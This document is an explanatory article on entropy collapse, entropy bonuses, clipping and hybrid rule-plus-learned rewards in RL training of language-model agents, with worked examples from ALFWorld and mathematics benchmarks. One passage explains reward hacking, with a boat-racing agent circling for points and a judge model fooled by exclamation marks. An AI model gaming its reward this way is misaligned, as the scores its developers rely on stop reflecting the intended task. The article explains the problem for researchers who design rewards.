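# Entropy regularisation and hybrid rewards in reinforcement learning for language-model agents

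## How agents are trained by reinforcement, and what entropy and reward mean there

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A system acts and receives a score, and the training program adjusts the system so that actions that led to high scores become more likely. Developers apply it to large language models that have already learned to predict text, both to make them better at mathematics and programming and to turn them into agents. An agent is a model that acts over many steps in an environment, such as a web shop, a phone or a simulated house.

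Reinforcement learning has two problems. First, training tends to narrow the model's behaviour until it approaches every attempt in nearly the same way and learns very little from further attempts. Developers counter this by controlling entropy, which measures how random the model's choices are. Entropy regularisation does this by giving the model a small bonus for randomness. Second, the score can rise without the model completing the task. Some developers address this with a hybrid reward, which combines scores from fixed rules with scores from trained models.

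Most experiments with entropy regularisation or hybrid rewards use mathematics problems that the model answers in a single response. An agent's task has more parts, which makes it easier to see what entropy and reward mean.

### A household task, from prompt to reward

Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built *ALFWorld*, a simulated house with a version that runs entirely on text. It has six types of task. In some, the agent only has to find an object and put it somewhere, while in others it must first clean, heat or cool the object. *Multi$^2$* (2026), a paper on teams of language-model agents, gives a typical example in which the agent must clean a spatula and put it on the dining table.

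The model starts from a prompt that contains this instruction, a description of the room and a list of permitted commands. In *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026), the prompt casts the model as a home robot with ten skills, including "go to", "take", "open" and "clean". In a possible attempt, the agent writes a few sentences of reasoning and the command to go to the first drawer. The environment returns a message that the drawer is closed. The agent opens it, sees no spatula, and finds one in the second drawer. It tries to clean the spatula there and gets "Nothing happens", the environment's standard response to a failed command. The agent then walks to the sink, cleans the spatula, walks to the table and puts it down.

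Each exchange of a command and a reply is one turn. A trajectory is the complete attempt, including everything the model wrote and every reply from the environment. At the end, a program checks whether a clean spatula is on the table and gives a reward of 1 if so and 0 if not. *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that an ALFWorld attempt can take up to 50 steps and more than 20,000 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. The model can therefore make 20,000 small decisions and receive a single 0 or 1, which does not show that the trip to the sink helped and the trip to the first drawer did not.

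### Policies and their entropy

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy, which is a rule $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ that gives every possible next token $a$ a probability, given the state $s$, the text so far. Training changes only $\theta$, the model's adjustable numbers. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that when a model only writes text, the policy is the only source of randomness, because the next state is the old text with one token added. For an agent, the text also includes the environment's replies, which the agent cannot choose.

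Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)) = -\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Entropy calculated with the natural logarithm is measured in nats. Suppose the agent has written "go to drawer" and only two continuations are possible, "1" and "2". If each has probability 0.5, the entropy is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. If the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, it is $0.99 \times 0.01005 + 0.01 \times 4.605 \approx 0.056$ nats, about a twelfth as much. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens would have an entropy of about 11.5 nats.

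Policy entropy is the average of this quantity over the positions in sampled text. The average hides differences between positions, because the next token is nearly forced at many of them. Yang and colleagues note that entropy is higher at tokens where a plan forms or changes than at tokens that carry it out. If policy entropy falls to near zero during training (entropy collapse), sampled attempts hardly differ from one another.

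### From reward to update

Training compares the reward for each attempt with the reward that was expected, because a reward of 1 provides no new information on a task that the model always completes. The advantage, $A$, is the actual reward minus the expected one. Training raises the probability of the tokens in an attempt if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative, and the size of the advantage scales the update.

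Large pushes can wreck a policy, particularly when the program takes several steps on the same batch of attempts. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) answered this with proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO tracks the ratio between a token's probability now and its probability when the model sampled it, and maximises

$$L^{\mathrm{CLIP}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\!\left[\min\!\big(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\right], \qquad r_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

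Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time. If its advantage is positive, the objective stops growing once the probability rises to 0.12, and if its advantage is negative, once the probability falls to 0.08. Clipping removes the incentive to go past these limits, but other updates can still push the probability beyond them. The minimum in the objective makes the clipping one-sided. If other updates have lowered a good token's probability to 0.07, the clip does not apply, and the token's own update raises the probability at full strength.

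Schulman and colleagues ran each variant three times on each of seven simulated robot tasks, using small networks with two 64-unit layers. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. Using neither clipping nor a penalty averaged −0.39, which is worse than a random policy.

PPO usually gets its advantages from a second network, which learns to predict the reward from each state. For a language model this network is typically about as large as the policy, and it has to learn per-token predictions from a reward that arrives only at the end. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, dropped it. Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, samples $G$ attempts at the same prompt and lets them serve as each other's standard:

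$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token of attempt $i$ gets the same $A_i$. Let $n_i$ be the number of tokens that the model wrote in attempt $i$, and let $C_{i,t}$ be PPO's clipped term (the minimum in the formula above) for token $t$ of that attempt, with $A_i$ as the advantage. The full objective is then

$$J_{\mathrm{GRPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t \le n_i}\big(C_{i,t} - \beta\, D_{i,t}\big)\right]$$

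The last term is the KL penalty, weighted by $\beta$. $D$ estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model (usually the model before reinforcement learning). Earlier methods subtracted the penalty from the reward at each token. GRPO puts it directly into the objective, so it doesn't enter the calculation of the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question and $\beta = 0.04$, and reported that accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

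Suppose four attempts at the spatula task earn the rewards (1, 0, 0, 0). The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The successful attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx 1.73$, and each failed one gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. (Code that divides by $G-1$ when it computes the standard deviation gets 1.5 and −0.5.) The four advantages sum to zero. Multiplying all the rewards by 0.01 would not change the advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale.

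Every token of the successful attempt receives the +1.73, including those spent on the failed command and on searching the first drawer, where the agent found nothing. The −0.58 also applies to a whole attempt, so sensible early steps are penalised even if the attempt went wrong only near the end. Feng and colleagues refine this by finding states that several attempts reached, such as standing in front of the same closed drawer, and comparing what each attempt did next. They report gains of more than 12% over plain GRPO on ALFWorld, with Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

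### When every attempt scores the same

If all four attempts fail, the rewards are (0, 0, 0, 0), so every difference from the mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 0 too. The formula is then undefined, but a program that adds a tiny constant to the denominator gets four advantages of exactly zero. The reward therefore does not change the model's weights, although the model has used perhaps 80,000 tokens on the group. Four successes give the same result. A group in which all attempts fail or all succeed is called a uniform group.

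Bay and Yearick (2026) work out how much this costs in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. For rewards of 0 or 1, they show that the first GRPO step on a prompt with $k$ successes in $G$ attempts is

$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\bar{s}_+$ is the average direction of parameter change that would make the successful attempts more likely, and $\bar{s}_-$ is the same for the failed ones. The standard deviation multiplies the contrast between success and failure. It is 0.5 for an even split and 0.433 for one success in four, and when it is zero the contrast disappears.

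If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, a group of $G$ attempts is uniform (all successes or all failures) with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. With eight attempts, that is under 1% at a 50% success rate and 66% at a 5% success rate. Bay and Yearick applied this to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems for which other researchers had recorded how often Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, succeeded in 64 tries. At a group size of eight, 44% of the groups would be uniform, and at 64, 17% still would be. They report that 11.2% of the problems would give no training signal at any group size, because the model solved them always or never. That figure is probably too high, since a model that fails a problem 64 times may still solve it on a later try. These percentages come from single-turn mathematics with one fixed model, so they do not carry over to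 household tasks. The formula still applies there, and it implies that uniform groups will be common wherever an agent's success rate is very low or very high.

One remedy is to discard uniform groups and sample new prompts until the batch is full. DAPO, a widely used variant of GRPO, does this and calls it dynamic sampling. It required 3.5 times as much sampling in a simulation by Bay and Yearick, which used 6,000 artificial prompts with one adjustable number each and no language model. The share of uniform groups in the simulation also rose as training went on, because the policy's answers to prompts it had mastered were all correct.

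Uniform groups are one reason people who care about rewards also care about entropy. When a policy has lost nearly all its randomness, its eight attempts at a task are nearly identical, so they succeed or fail together unless the environment itself behaves randomly. A uniform group removes only the task reward's contribution to the update. The KL penalty and any entropy bonus do not pass through the advantages, so they still change the policy on prompts where the reward gives no guidance.

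### The entropy bonus

Entropy regularisation replaces the plain goal, the expected reward, with a sum:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}[R(\tau)] + \lambda\, H(\pi_\theta)$$

Here $\tau$ is a trajectory, $R(\tau)$ its reward and $H(\pi_\theta)$ the policy entropy. The added term is the entropy bonus, and $\lambda$, the entropy coefficient, sets how many units of reward one nat is worth. (Some authors add the entropy up over all the tokens of an attempt instead of averaging it, so one paper's $\lambda$ may mean something quite different in another.)

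The entropy bonus changes which policy is best, as well as how training reaches it. Suppose an agent chooses once between a right option worth 1 and a wrong option worth 0. Without a bonus, the best policy always picks the right option. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the policy that maximises the sum of expected reward and bonus picks it 99.3% of the time, and with $\lambda = 1$ only 73%. A larger $\lambda$ therefore produces more exploration, but the best policy also makes more wrong choices.

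The idea is much older than language-model training. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (Shen, 2025) traces it to a 1991 paper by Williams and Peng. A3C, a 2016 method that trains many copies of an agent in parallel, made it common in training on video games. Schulman and colleagues include it as an optional term in PPO's objective, though they left it out of the robot comparison above. Soft actor-critic, published in 2018 and popular in robotics, went furthest by building the whole method around the sum of reward and entropy.

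The entropy bonus helped in those fields because a policy can learn only from the actions it tries. If the best action is never sampled, training reinforces the best of the sampled actions instead. This makes the untried action even less likely to be sampled, and the policy settles on a mediocre one. The bonus pulls the policy towards the uniform policy, which gives every action the same probability, so rare actions remain likely enough to be sampled and rewarded. When there are few actions, the policy can try each of them without much extra sampling. Shen says that classic control and games typically have hundreds of actions and hundreds of steps. A language model chooses among a hundred thousand tokens or more at every step, and nearly all of them are useless, so experiments are needed to determine whether the bonus still helps.

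Two other devices also affect how random the model's output is. A KL penalty ties the policy to a particular model. Written out, the divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = -H(\pi_\theta) - \sum_a \pi_\theta(a)\ln \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)$$

so penalising it does reward entropy, but the second term charges the policy for every bit of probability that it puts on tokens the reference model would rarely produce. Only when the reference gives all tokens equal probability do the two devices coincide. Let the reference choose between the drawers with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01. A policy of (0.5, 0.5) earns the full entropy bonus for two options, 0.693 nats, while the KL penalty charges it 1.61 nats. A policy that copies the reference pays no KL penalty and earns almost no bonus. Where the reference model is confident, the two pull in opposite directions.

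Changing the sampling temperature does not itself change the model's parameters. The model computes a raw score for each token, and the sampler divides the scores by a number $T$ before converting them into probabilities. At $T = 2$, the confident policy (0.99, 0.01) produces samples at about (0.91, 0.09), and the entropy rises from 0.056 to 0.31 nats. Setting $T$ back to 1 restores the original policy. Temperature does affect training indirectly, because it changes which attempts the model is trained on, but it does not add a reward for staying random to the objective.

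### Where the rewards come from

The spatula task has a rule-based reward, a score computed by a fixed program called a verifier. Other verifiers run unit tests on code or compare the last number in an arithmetic answer with the key. These programs are consistent and take little compute, but Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) observe in their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that verifiers need a known answer or an exact specification, and that many of them score only the finished result. They cannot judge qualities that lack an exact specification, such as whether a thank-you letter is gracious.

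A learned reward can at least try. In the common recipe, people compare pairs of texts, and a reward model $R_\phi$ learns to score the preferred text $y^+$ above the rejected one $y^-$ for the same prompt $x$ by minimising

$$-\ln \sigma\!\big(R_\phi(x, y^+) - R_\phi(x, y^-)\big)$$

In this formula $\sigma$ is the logistic function, not the standard deviation above, and it turns a difference in scores into a probability. The reward model then scores any thank-you letter. Alternatively, a general language model acts as judge and grades the letter according to written instructions. GRPO was first used with learned rewards. The scores in *DeepSeekMath* came from a reward model, and rule-based rewards for mathematics became popular afterwards.

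A learned reward is reliable only near the examples it learned from. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) describes how training the policy makes this weakness worse. As the policy improves, its texts become less like those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model has to extrapolate. Training for high scores also moves the policy towards texts that the reward model overrates.

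A hybrid reward combines the two sources. For a party invitation, a program could check that the date and the address appear while a judge model scores the warmth of the tone, and the training reward could be

$$R = R_{\mathrm{rule}} + w\, R_{\mathrm{learned}}$$

with $w$ as a fixed weight. (A weighted sum is the simplest of several ways to combine them.) The learned part also breaks up uniform groups, since four invitations that all lack the address will rarely get the same mark for warmth. In such a group the judge alone decides the advantages. And because GRPO divides out the scale, making $w$ small does not make them smaller.

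Any reward that training optimises is a proxy for what the designers want. Reward hacking means gaining that reward in ways that do not serve the intended goal. Yang and colleagues repeat the standard harmless example, in which an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for collecting items along the course. It found a small circuit where it could collect the same items repeatedly, and it never finished the race. The score came from a fixed rule, not a trained model, so fixed rules can be hacked too. A judge model can be hacked in additional ways. If exclamation marks happen to raise its scores for warmth, the agent will learn to fill the invitations with them.

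### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how to control entropy in language models and, to some extent, whether to control it at all. Some see falling entropy as a side effect of the update rule and would correct the rule. Others want an entropy bonus, usually a modified one, and people who train multi-turn agents have argued for keeping entropy steady throughout training. Yang and colleagues cite strong results both with and without an explicit bonus, which suggests that the answer depends on the setting. The deciding factor would be whether random token choices produce attempts that differ in ways that affect the reward.

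The other disagreement is over which rewards to trust. Verifiers are harder for the policy to exploit but work on few kinds of task, while learned rewards cover nearly every task but are wrong in cases that nobody has identified. Yang and colleagues warn that every component added to a reward gives the policy something else to exploit. If so, a hybrid reward could have the faults of both its parts. Advocates of hybrids expect each part to catch errors that the other misses.

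## Why entropy collapses, and the case for correcting the update

Researchers who want to correct the update argue that entropy collapse has an identifiable cause. If a small share of the tokens in each batch causes most of the collapse, finding those tokens and restraining their updates should be safer than adding an entropy bonus, which pushes the policy towards randomness everywhere. The evidence comes almost entirely from single-turn mathematics and programming tasks with rule-based rewards.

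### A law linking accuracy to entropy

The argument starts with *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained 11 base models from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math), with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. They used no entropy bonus or KL penalty, sampled eight responses per prompt and discarded groups whose responses all received the same reward.

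In every run entropy dropped steeply at the start and then kept falling towards zero. Accuracy on held-out problems rose just as quickly and then levelled off. Averaged over 11 runs of 2,400 gradient steps, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. After 800 steps there was almost nothing left of either. Plotting accuracy $R$ against policy entropy $H$ gave a curve with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

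$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

With invented values of $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.75$, the law predicts an accuracy of 25.5% at an entropy of 0.5 nats, 41.8% at 0.1 nats and 45% at zero. Entropy cannot go below zero, so while the law holds, further training cannot raise accuracy above 45%, which is $b - a$.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and forecast the next 200 with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in programming. The curve for Qwen2.5-7B did not change when they computed advantages with methods other than GRPO's. Both $a$ and $b$ also changed smoothly with model size, so a developer could estimate a large model's ceiling from smaller models. Cui and colleagues conclude that a policy gains accuracy by using up entropy, and that it stops improving when the entropy runs out.

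They also report that simply adding an entropy bonus was ineffective. *Rediscovering Entropy Regularization* (2025) argues for a bonus whose weight adjusts automatically, but agrees that a fixed weight is ineffective, because a small one doesn't prevent the collapse and a large one may make entropy explode.

### Why rewarding a confident model lowers its entropy

Let $z_a$ be the model's raw score, or logit, for a possible next token $a$. Raising one logit slightly changes the entropy at the rate

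$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z_a} = -\pi(a)\,\big(\ln \pi(a) + H\big)$$

The quantity $-\ln \pi(a)$ measures how surprising a token is, and $H$ is the average surprise. So raising the logit of a token that is less surprising than average lowers the entropy, and raising the logit of a more surprising one increases it. An update changes many logits at once. Adding up their effects gives, to first order,

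$$\Delta H \approx -\sum_a \pi(a)\,\big(\ln \pi(a) + H\big)\,\Delta z_a = -\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, \Delta z_a\big)$$

The last step works because the average of $\ln \pi(a)$ is $-H$, which makes the bracket a deviation from the mean. (*CE-GPPO* (2025), a paper on clipping, goes through the same derivation.) Under a method called natural policy gradient, each logit changes by the learning rate $\eta$ times the token's advantage $A(a)$, so

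$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\ln \pi(a),\, A(a)\big)$$

Entropy therefore falls when the likely tokens have the high advantages. Let the household agent choose "drawer 1" with probability 0.8 and "drawer 2" with probability 0.2, and let the advantages be +0.5 and −2. The average advantage is $0.8 \times 0.5 - 0.2 \times 2 = 0$, so the covariance is just the average product:

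$$0.8 \times (-0.223) \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times (-1.609) \times (-2) \approx 0.55$$

With $\eta = 0.1$, the formula predicts that entropy falls by 0.055 nats. The exact new probabilities are 0.837 and 0.163, and the entropy drops from 0.500 to 0.445 nats, very close to the prediction. If the signs of the advantages are reversed, to −0.5 and +2, the covariance is −0.55. The probabilities then move to 0.757 and 0.243, and the entropy rises to about 0.555 nats.

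Ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each logit's change by the token's probability, which reduces the covariance in the example to about +0.18 but leaves it positive.

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, sort the possible updates into four cases:

| | Successful attempt | Failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | entropy falls | entropy rises |
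| Unlikely token | entropy rises | entropy falls |

All four happen in every batch, so the outcome depends on which dominate. Sampled text consists mostly of likely tokens, and in a successful attempt training pushes those tokens up. Hao and colleagues tested the reasoning by training on only half the evidence. Entropy collapsed rapidly when the policy learned only from successes, and it stayed high when the policy learned only from failures. (Some developers therefore give successful attempts less weight.)

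The covariance is usually positive because a pre-trained model tends to be right where it is confident. Cui and colleagues measured it while training Qwen2.5-7B with an unclipped form of GRPO, treating each whole response as one action. The covariance stayed positive throughout and was highest on easy prompts. It was large early on, when entropy fell fast, and shrank as the fall slowed.

*Token-Level Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that a covariance of zero leaves entropy unchanged, but this is true only to first order. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) extends the calculation to second order and finds an extra loss of entropy that grows with the variance of the advantages. In a policy of (0.5, 0.5), for example, both options have the same log-probability, so the covariance is zero whatever the advantages are, but any update that favours one option lowers the entropy. Chance differences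 in reward can therefore slowly reduce entropy, even if they are unrelated to how likely the tokens were.

### Clip-Cov and KL-Cov

A covariance is an average, and each token contributes its log-probability minus the mean log-probability, multiplied by its advantage minus the mean advantage. In the example, the likely drawer contributes 0.14 and the unlikely one 2.2, about sixteen times as much. Cui and colleagues proposed two methods that act on the tokens with high contributions.

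Clip-Cov samples attempts and computes advantages exactly as GRPO does. It then calculates every token's contribution and leaves a small random share of the tokens with positive contributions out of the update. KL-Cov instead ranks the tokens by contribution and, for those at the top, penalises the policy for moving away from the probabilities it had when it sampled them. The policy still learns from these tokens, but more slowly, and all the others get the ordinary update. In both methods, the developer can raise or lower entropy by changing the threshold that sets how many tokens to restrain.

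verl's *Recipe* (2025), the page for Cui and colleagues' code in the documentation of an open-source training library, gives their results on seven mathematics benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, AIME and AMC, come from American school competitions. The table gives accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5 models.

| Method | 7B, average | 7B, AMC | 32B, average | 32B, AIME 2024 | 32B, AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
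| GRPO | 38.6 | 58.7 | 45.8 | 21.8 | 69.7 |
| GRPO with a raised upper clip | 38.8 | 56.6 | 47.2 | 35.6 | 69.5 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 58.2 | 50.3 | 32.3 | 67.2 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 61.4 | 52.2 | 36.8 | 74.5 |

When the baseline's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was still more than ten times higher. The 6.4-point gain at 32 billion parameters is the best single result for correcting the update, but it deserves some caution. verl's claim that both methods improve on all benchmarks does not hold for Clip-Cov, which scored below plain GRPO on AMC at both sizes. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 15-point gain there amounts to four or five problems, and verl does not give the number of training runs or how much their results varied.

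Practitioners' experience is also mixed. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from reinforcement-learning runs, recommends Clip-Cov over both a general entropy bonus and a looser clip. But in one run it describes, Clip-Cov brought an early improvement and then response length collapsed. In another run, without Clip-Cov, entropy stayed up but accuracy fluctuated.

### What clipping does to rare tokens

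PPO's clip applies the same ratio limit to every token, which restricts increases in probability much more for rare tokens than for common ones. At a limit of 0.2, the clip removes the incentive to raise a token's probability from 0.01 past 0.012, or from 0.5 past 0.6. A token that starts above 0.83 never reaches the limit, because no probability exceeds 1.

DAPO, the GRPO variant that also introduced dynamic sampling, raises only the upper limit, usually to 0.28, and keeps the lower one at 0.2. This change is called Clip-Higher. The rare token can then rise from 0.01 to 0.0128 in one batch, and because the limit applies afresh to every batch, these increases compound. A token that moved exactly to its limit each time would need 16 batches to get from 0.01 to 0.5, compared with 22 when the upper limit is 0.2.

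Hao and colleagues counted clipping events in the first ten steps of GRPO and found that most involved low-probability tokens. For these tokens, the upper clip blocks updates from successful attempts that would have raised entropy, while the lower clip blocks updates from failed attempts that would have reduced it.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, varied both limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 problems. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 prevented the collapse, and entropy increased. Raising the lower limit to 0.28 instead produced the worst collapse of any setting, while reducing it to 0.12 left entropy higher than the default did. More updates per batch made entropy move faster in the direction it was already going.

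The cleanest demonstration that clipping has an effect of its own takes the reward's information away. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed training in which chance decides every reward. Without clipping, the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel on average. The upper clip deletes some of the upward pushes and leaves the downward ones, and the lower clip does the opposite. For natural policy gradient their theorem says that the first-order change is

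$$\Delta H \propto p\,(S_{\mathrm{low}} - H) - q\,(S_{\mathrm{high}} - H)$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities that a token passes the lower and the upper limit, and $S_{\mathrm{low}}$ and $S_{\mathrm{high}}$ are the average surprise of the tokens that do. If the clipped tokens are more surprising than average, both brackets are positive, so the lower clip raises entropy and the upper clip reduces it. Nothing guarantees that condition, and Park and colleagues say that counterexamples exist. But their estimates, averaged over three runs, stayed positive throughout training for a Qwen and a Llama model of about a billion parameters each. The proof also assumes a simpler optimiser than the one developers use.

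The experiments matched the theorem. Park and colleagues trained on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and replaced the rewards with coin flips. With both clip limits at 0.2, entropy fell in models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, although the random rewards gave them nothing to learn. Lowering only the lower limit offset this fall. With real rewards, removing the upper clip and setting the lower limit to 0.15 also kept the entropy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from collapsing or exploding. They report that controlling entropy through the clip improved pass@k (the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds) and preserved average accuracy.

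Entropy can also collapse without clipping. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a single update per batch, so each token's probability still equalled its value at sampling time and the clip never applied. Entropy fell sharply from about 0.25 nats within 50 steps and soon approached zero, much as it did with eight clipped updates per batch. Jin and colleagues also saw a collapse after removing the clip, though it was milder than under the default limits. With real rewards, then, the covariance is enough to cause a collapse, and the standard clip can add to it.

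### Choosing which tokens to train

At most positions in a response the next token is almost certain, which raises the question of whether training should use those positions at all. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) found higher entropy at words that guide or connect steps of reasoning, such as "first", "because" and "however". *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang et al., 2025) built a training method on this kind of observation, updating only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy and masking the rest. According to *PEAR* (2025), Wang et al. found that most of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from those few tokens.

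Cao, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning*, object that masking so many tokens may make training unstable. They think entropy collapses most easily at near-certain tokens, so training should still use these tokens but limit how far their probabilities change. Their method puts a KL penalty on low-entropy tokens and a stronger one on those that also have high covariance. It also orders the training problems, starting with those on which the model's sampled answers mostly agree. They report better results than other entropy-based methods on six benchmarks, with models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Since the method also changes the order of the problems, this comparison does not show how much the penalty contributed.

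Favouring high-entropy tokens doesn't necessarily protect entropy, either. *Reasoning with Exploration* adds an entropy term to the advantage, so that uncertain positions get larger updates. Hao and colleagues found that entropy also changes most at those positions, so larger updates there amplify any rise or fall. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, once entropy had begun to decline, it collapsed faster with this method than with plain GRPO. The same concern applies to training only on high-entropy tokens, and the argument for that method is about accuracy.

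### Estimating each token's effect

Later methods try to calculate what each token's update will do to entropy before applying it. Hao and colleagues derive this estimate for a context $s$:

$$\Delta H(s) \approx -\frac{\eta}{L}\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\!\left[\frac{\mathbb{I}_{\mathrm{clip}}\,A}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(a)}\;\pi(a)\big(1-\pi(a)\big)\big(\ln \pi(a) + H(s)\big)\right]$$

$L$ is the total length of the attempts in the group, and $\mathbb{I}_{\mathrm{clip}}$ is 0 for a clipped token and 1 otherwise. The bracket with the logarithm comes from the covariance derivation, and the factor $\pi(1-\pi)$ brings the effect close to zero for a token whose probability is close to 0 or 1.

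They compared both this estimate and Cui and colleagues' covariance with the measured changes in entropy during GRPO training of three models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The covariance had almost no correlation with the measured changes (between 0.00 and 0.05), while the new estimate reached about 0.4. Hao and colleagues attribute the covariance's poor result to an assumption that entropy is uniform across the prompts in a batch. Cui and colleagues had reported a close match, but they compared the shapes of two curves over a whole run, and any two quantities that start large and shrink will pass that test. Their derivation still holds, since the new formula has the same core. The paper calls its own approximation "tight", which is too strong, because a correlation of 0.4 means that a straight-line fit would explain only about a sixth of the variation.

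Hao and colleagues built STEER on this formula, giving less weight to tokens with an unusually large estimated effect. They report that it beat the earlier methods on six mathematics and three programming benchmarks.

Xu and colleagues use a similar estimate to balance the whole batch. Let $D$ be the total estimated decrease in entropy from the tokens that lower it, and $I$ the total increase from those that raise it. Their method, on-policy entropy flow optimisation, computes

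$$\lambda^* = \frac{D - I}{D + I}$$

and multiplies the entropy-raising updates by $1+\lambda^*$ and the entropy-lowering ones by $1-\lambda^*$. (This $\lambda^*$ is a balancing factor, unrelated to the entropy coefficient.) If $D = 3$ and $I = 1$, then $\lambda^* = 0.5$, and both sides come to 1.5. No token's update changes direction, and the objective needs no bonus. Xu and colleagues report the best accuracy and the steadiest entropy among the methods they compared, on six mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-4B-Base. Their method made one update per batch at a learning rate of $2.83 \times 10^{-6}$, whereas the clipped baselines made eight at $10^{-6}$, so the balancing was not the only difference.

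In *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) keep the clip but make its limits depend on the token's probability. They point out that a uniformly high upper limit also lets tokens that are already likely gain more. Their upper limit is therefore wide for rare tokens and narrow for common ones, which raises entropy. Giving the lower limit the same shape reduces entropy, because training can then further reduce the probability of unlikely tokens from failed attempts. They used both limits to schedule entropy during training. One schedule raises entropy in the first half of training and reduces it in the second, and another lets it oscillate, raising it whenever it falls to a fifth of its starting value. They report that the schedules mitigated collapse and improved accuracy on Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

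People who agree on correcting the update still disagree about how entropy should change. Xu and colleagues aim for no net change in each batch, while Chen and colleagues think entropy ought to fall late in training, when the policy should settle on what works.

### Whether low entropy causes the plateau

All of this matters much less if low entropy only accompanies a policy that has finished learning, and the fitted law can't establish whether that is the case. When $H$ is small, $e^H$ is close to $1 + H$, so the law is nearly a straight line over the last quarter of a nat. Two quantities that change fast and then level off together will fit such a line whether or not one causes the other. Forecasting the end of a run from its first 36 steps gives useful evidence that training is regular, but it doesn't show that losing entropy is what stops the policy from improving. Cui and colleagues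 say that the law may not be universal, because other researchers saw different patterns with other models and training data.

The coin-flip experiments count against the idea that a policy trades entropy for better performance, because the policy lost entropy without receiving any information. In at least one other experiment, a model improved without giving up entropy. Jin and colleagues used an adaptive bonus to hold entropy near its starting level in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and accuracy on AIME 2024 kept rising and ended above that of the run whose entropy had collapsed.

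Jin and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between entropy and accuracy during training. For average accuracy, it was +0.42 on AIME 2024, −0.13 on AMC 2023 and −0.89 on a programming benchmark, which gives little support for a general law. They found that training on about 600 problems gave roughly the same accuracy as training on all 17,000, although smaller training sets left the model with lower entropy.

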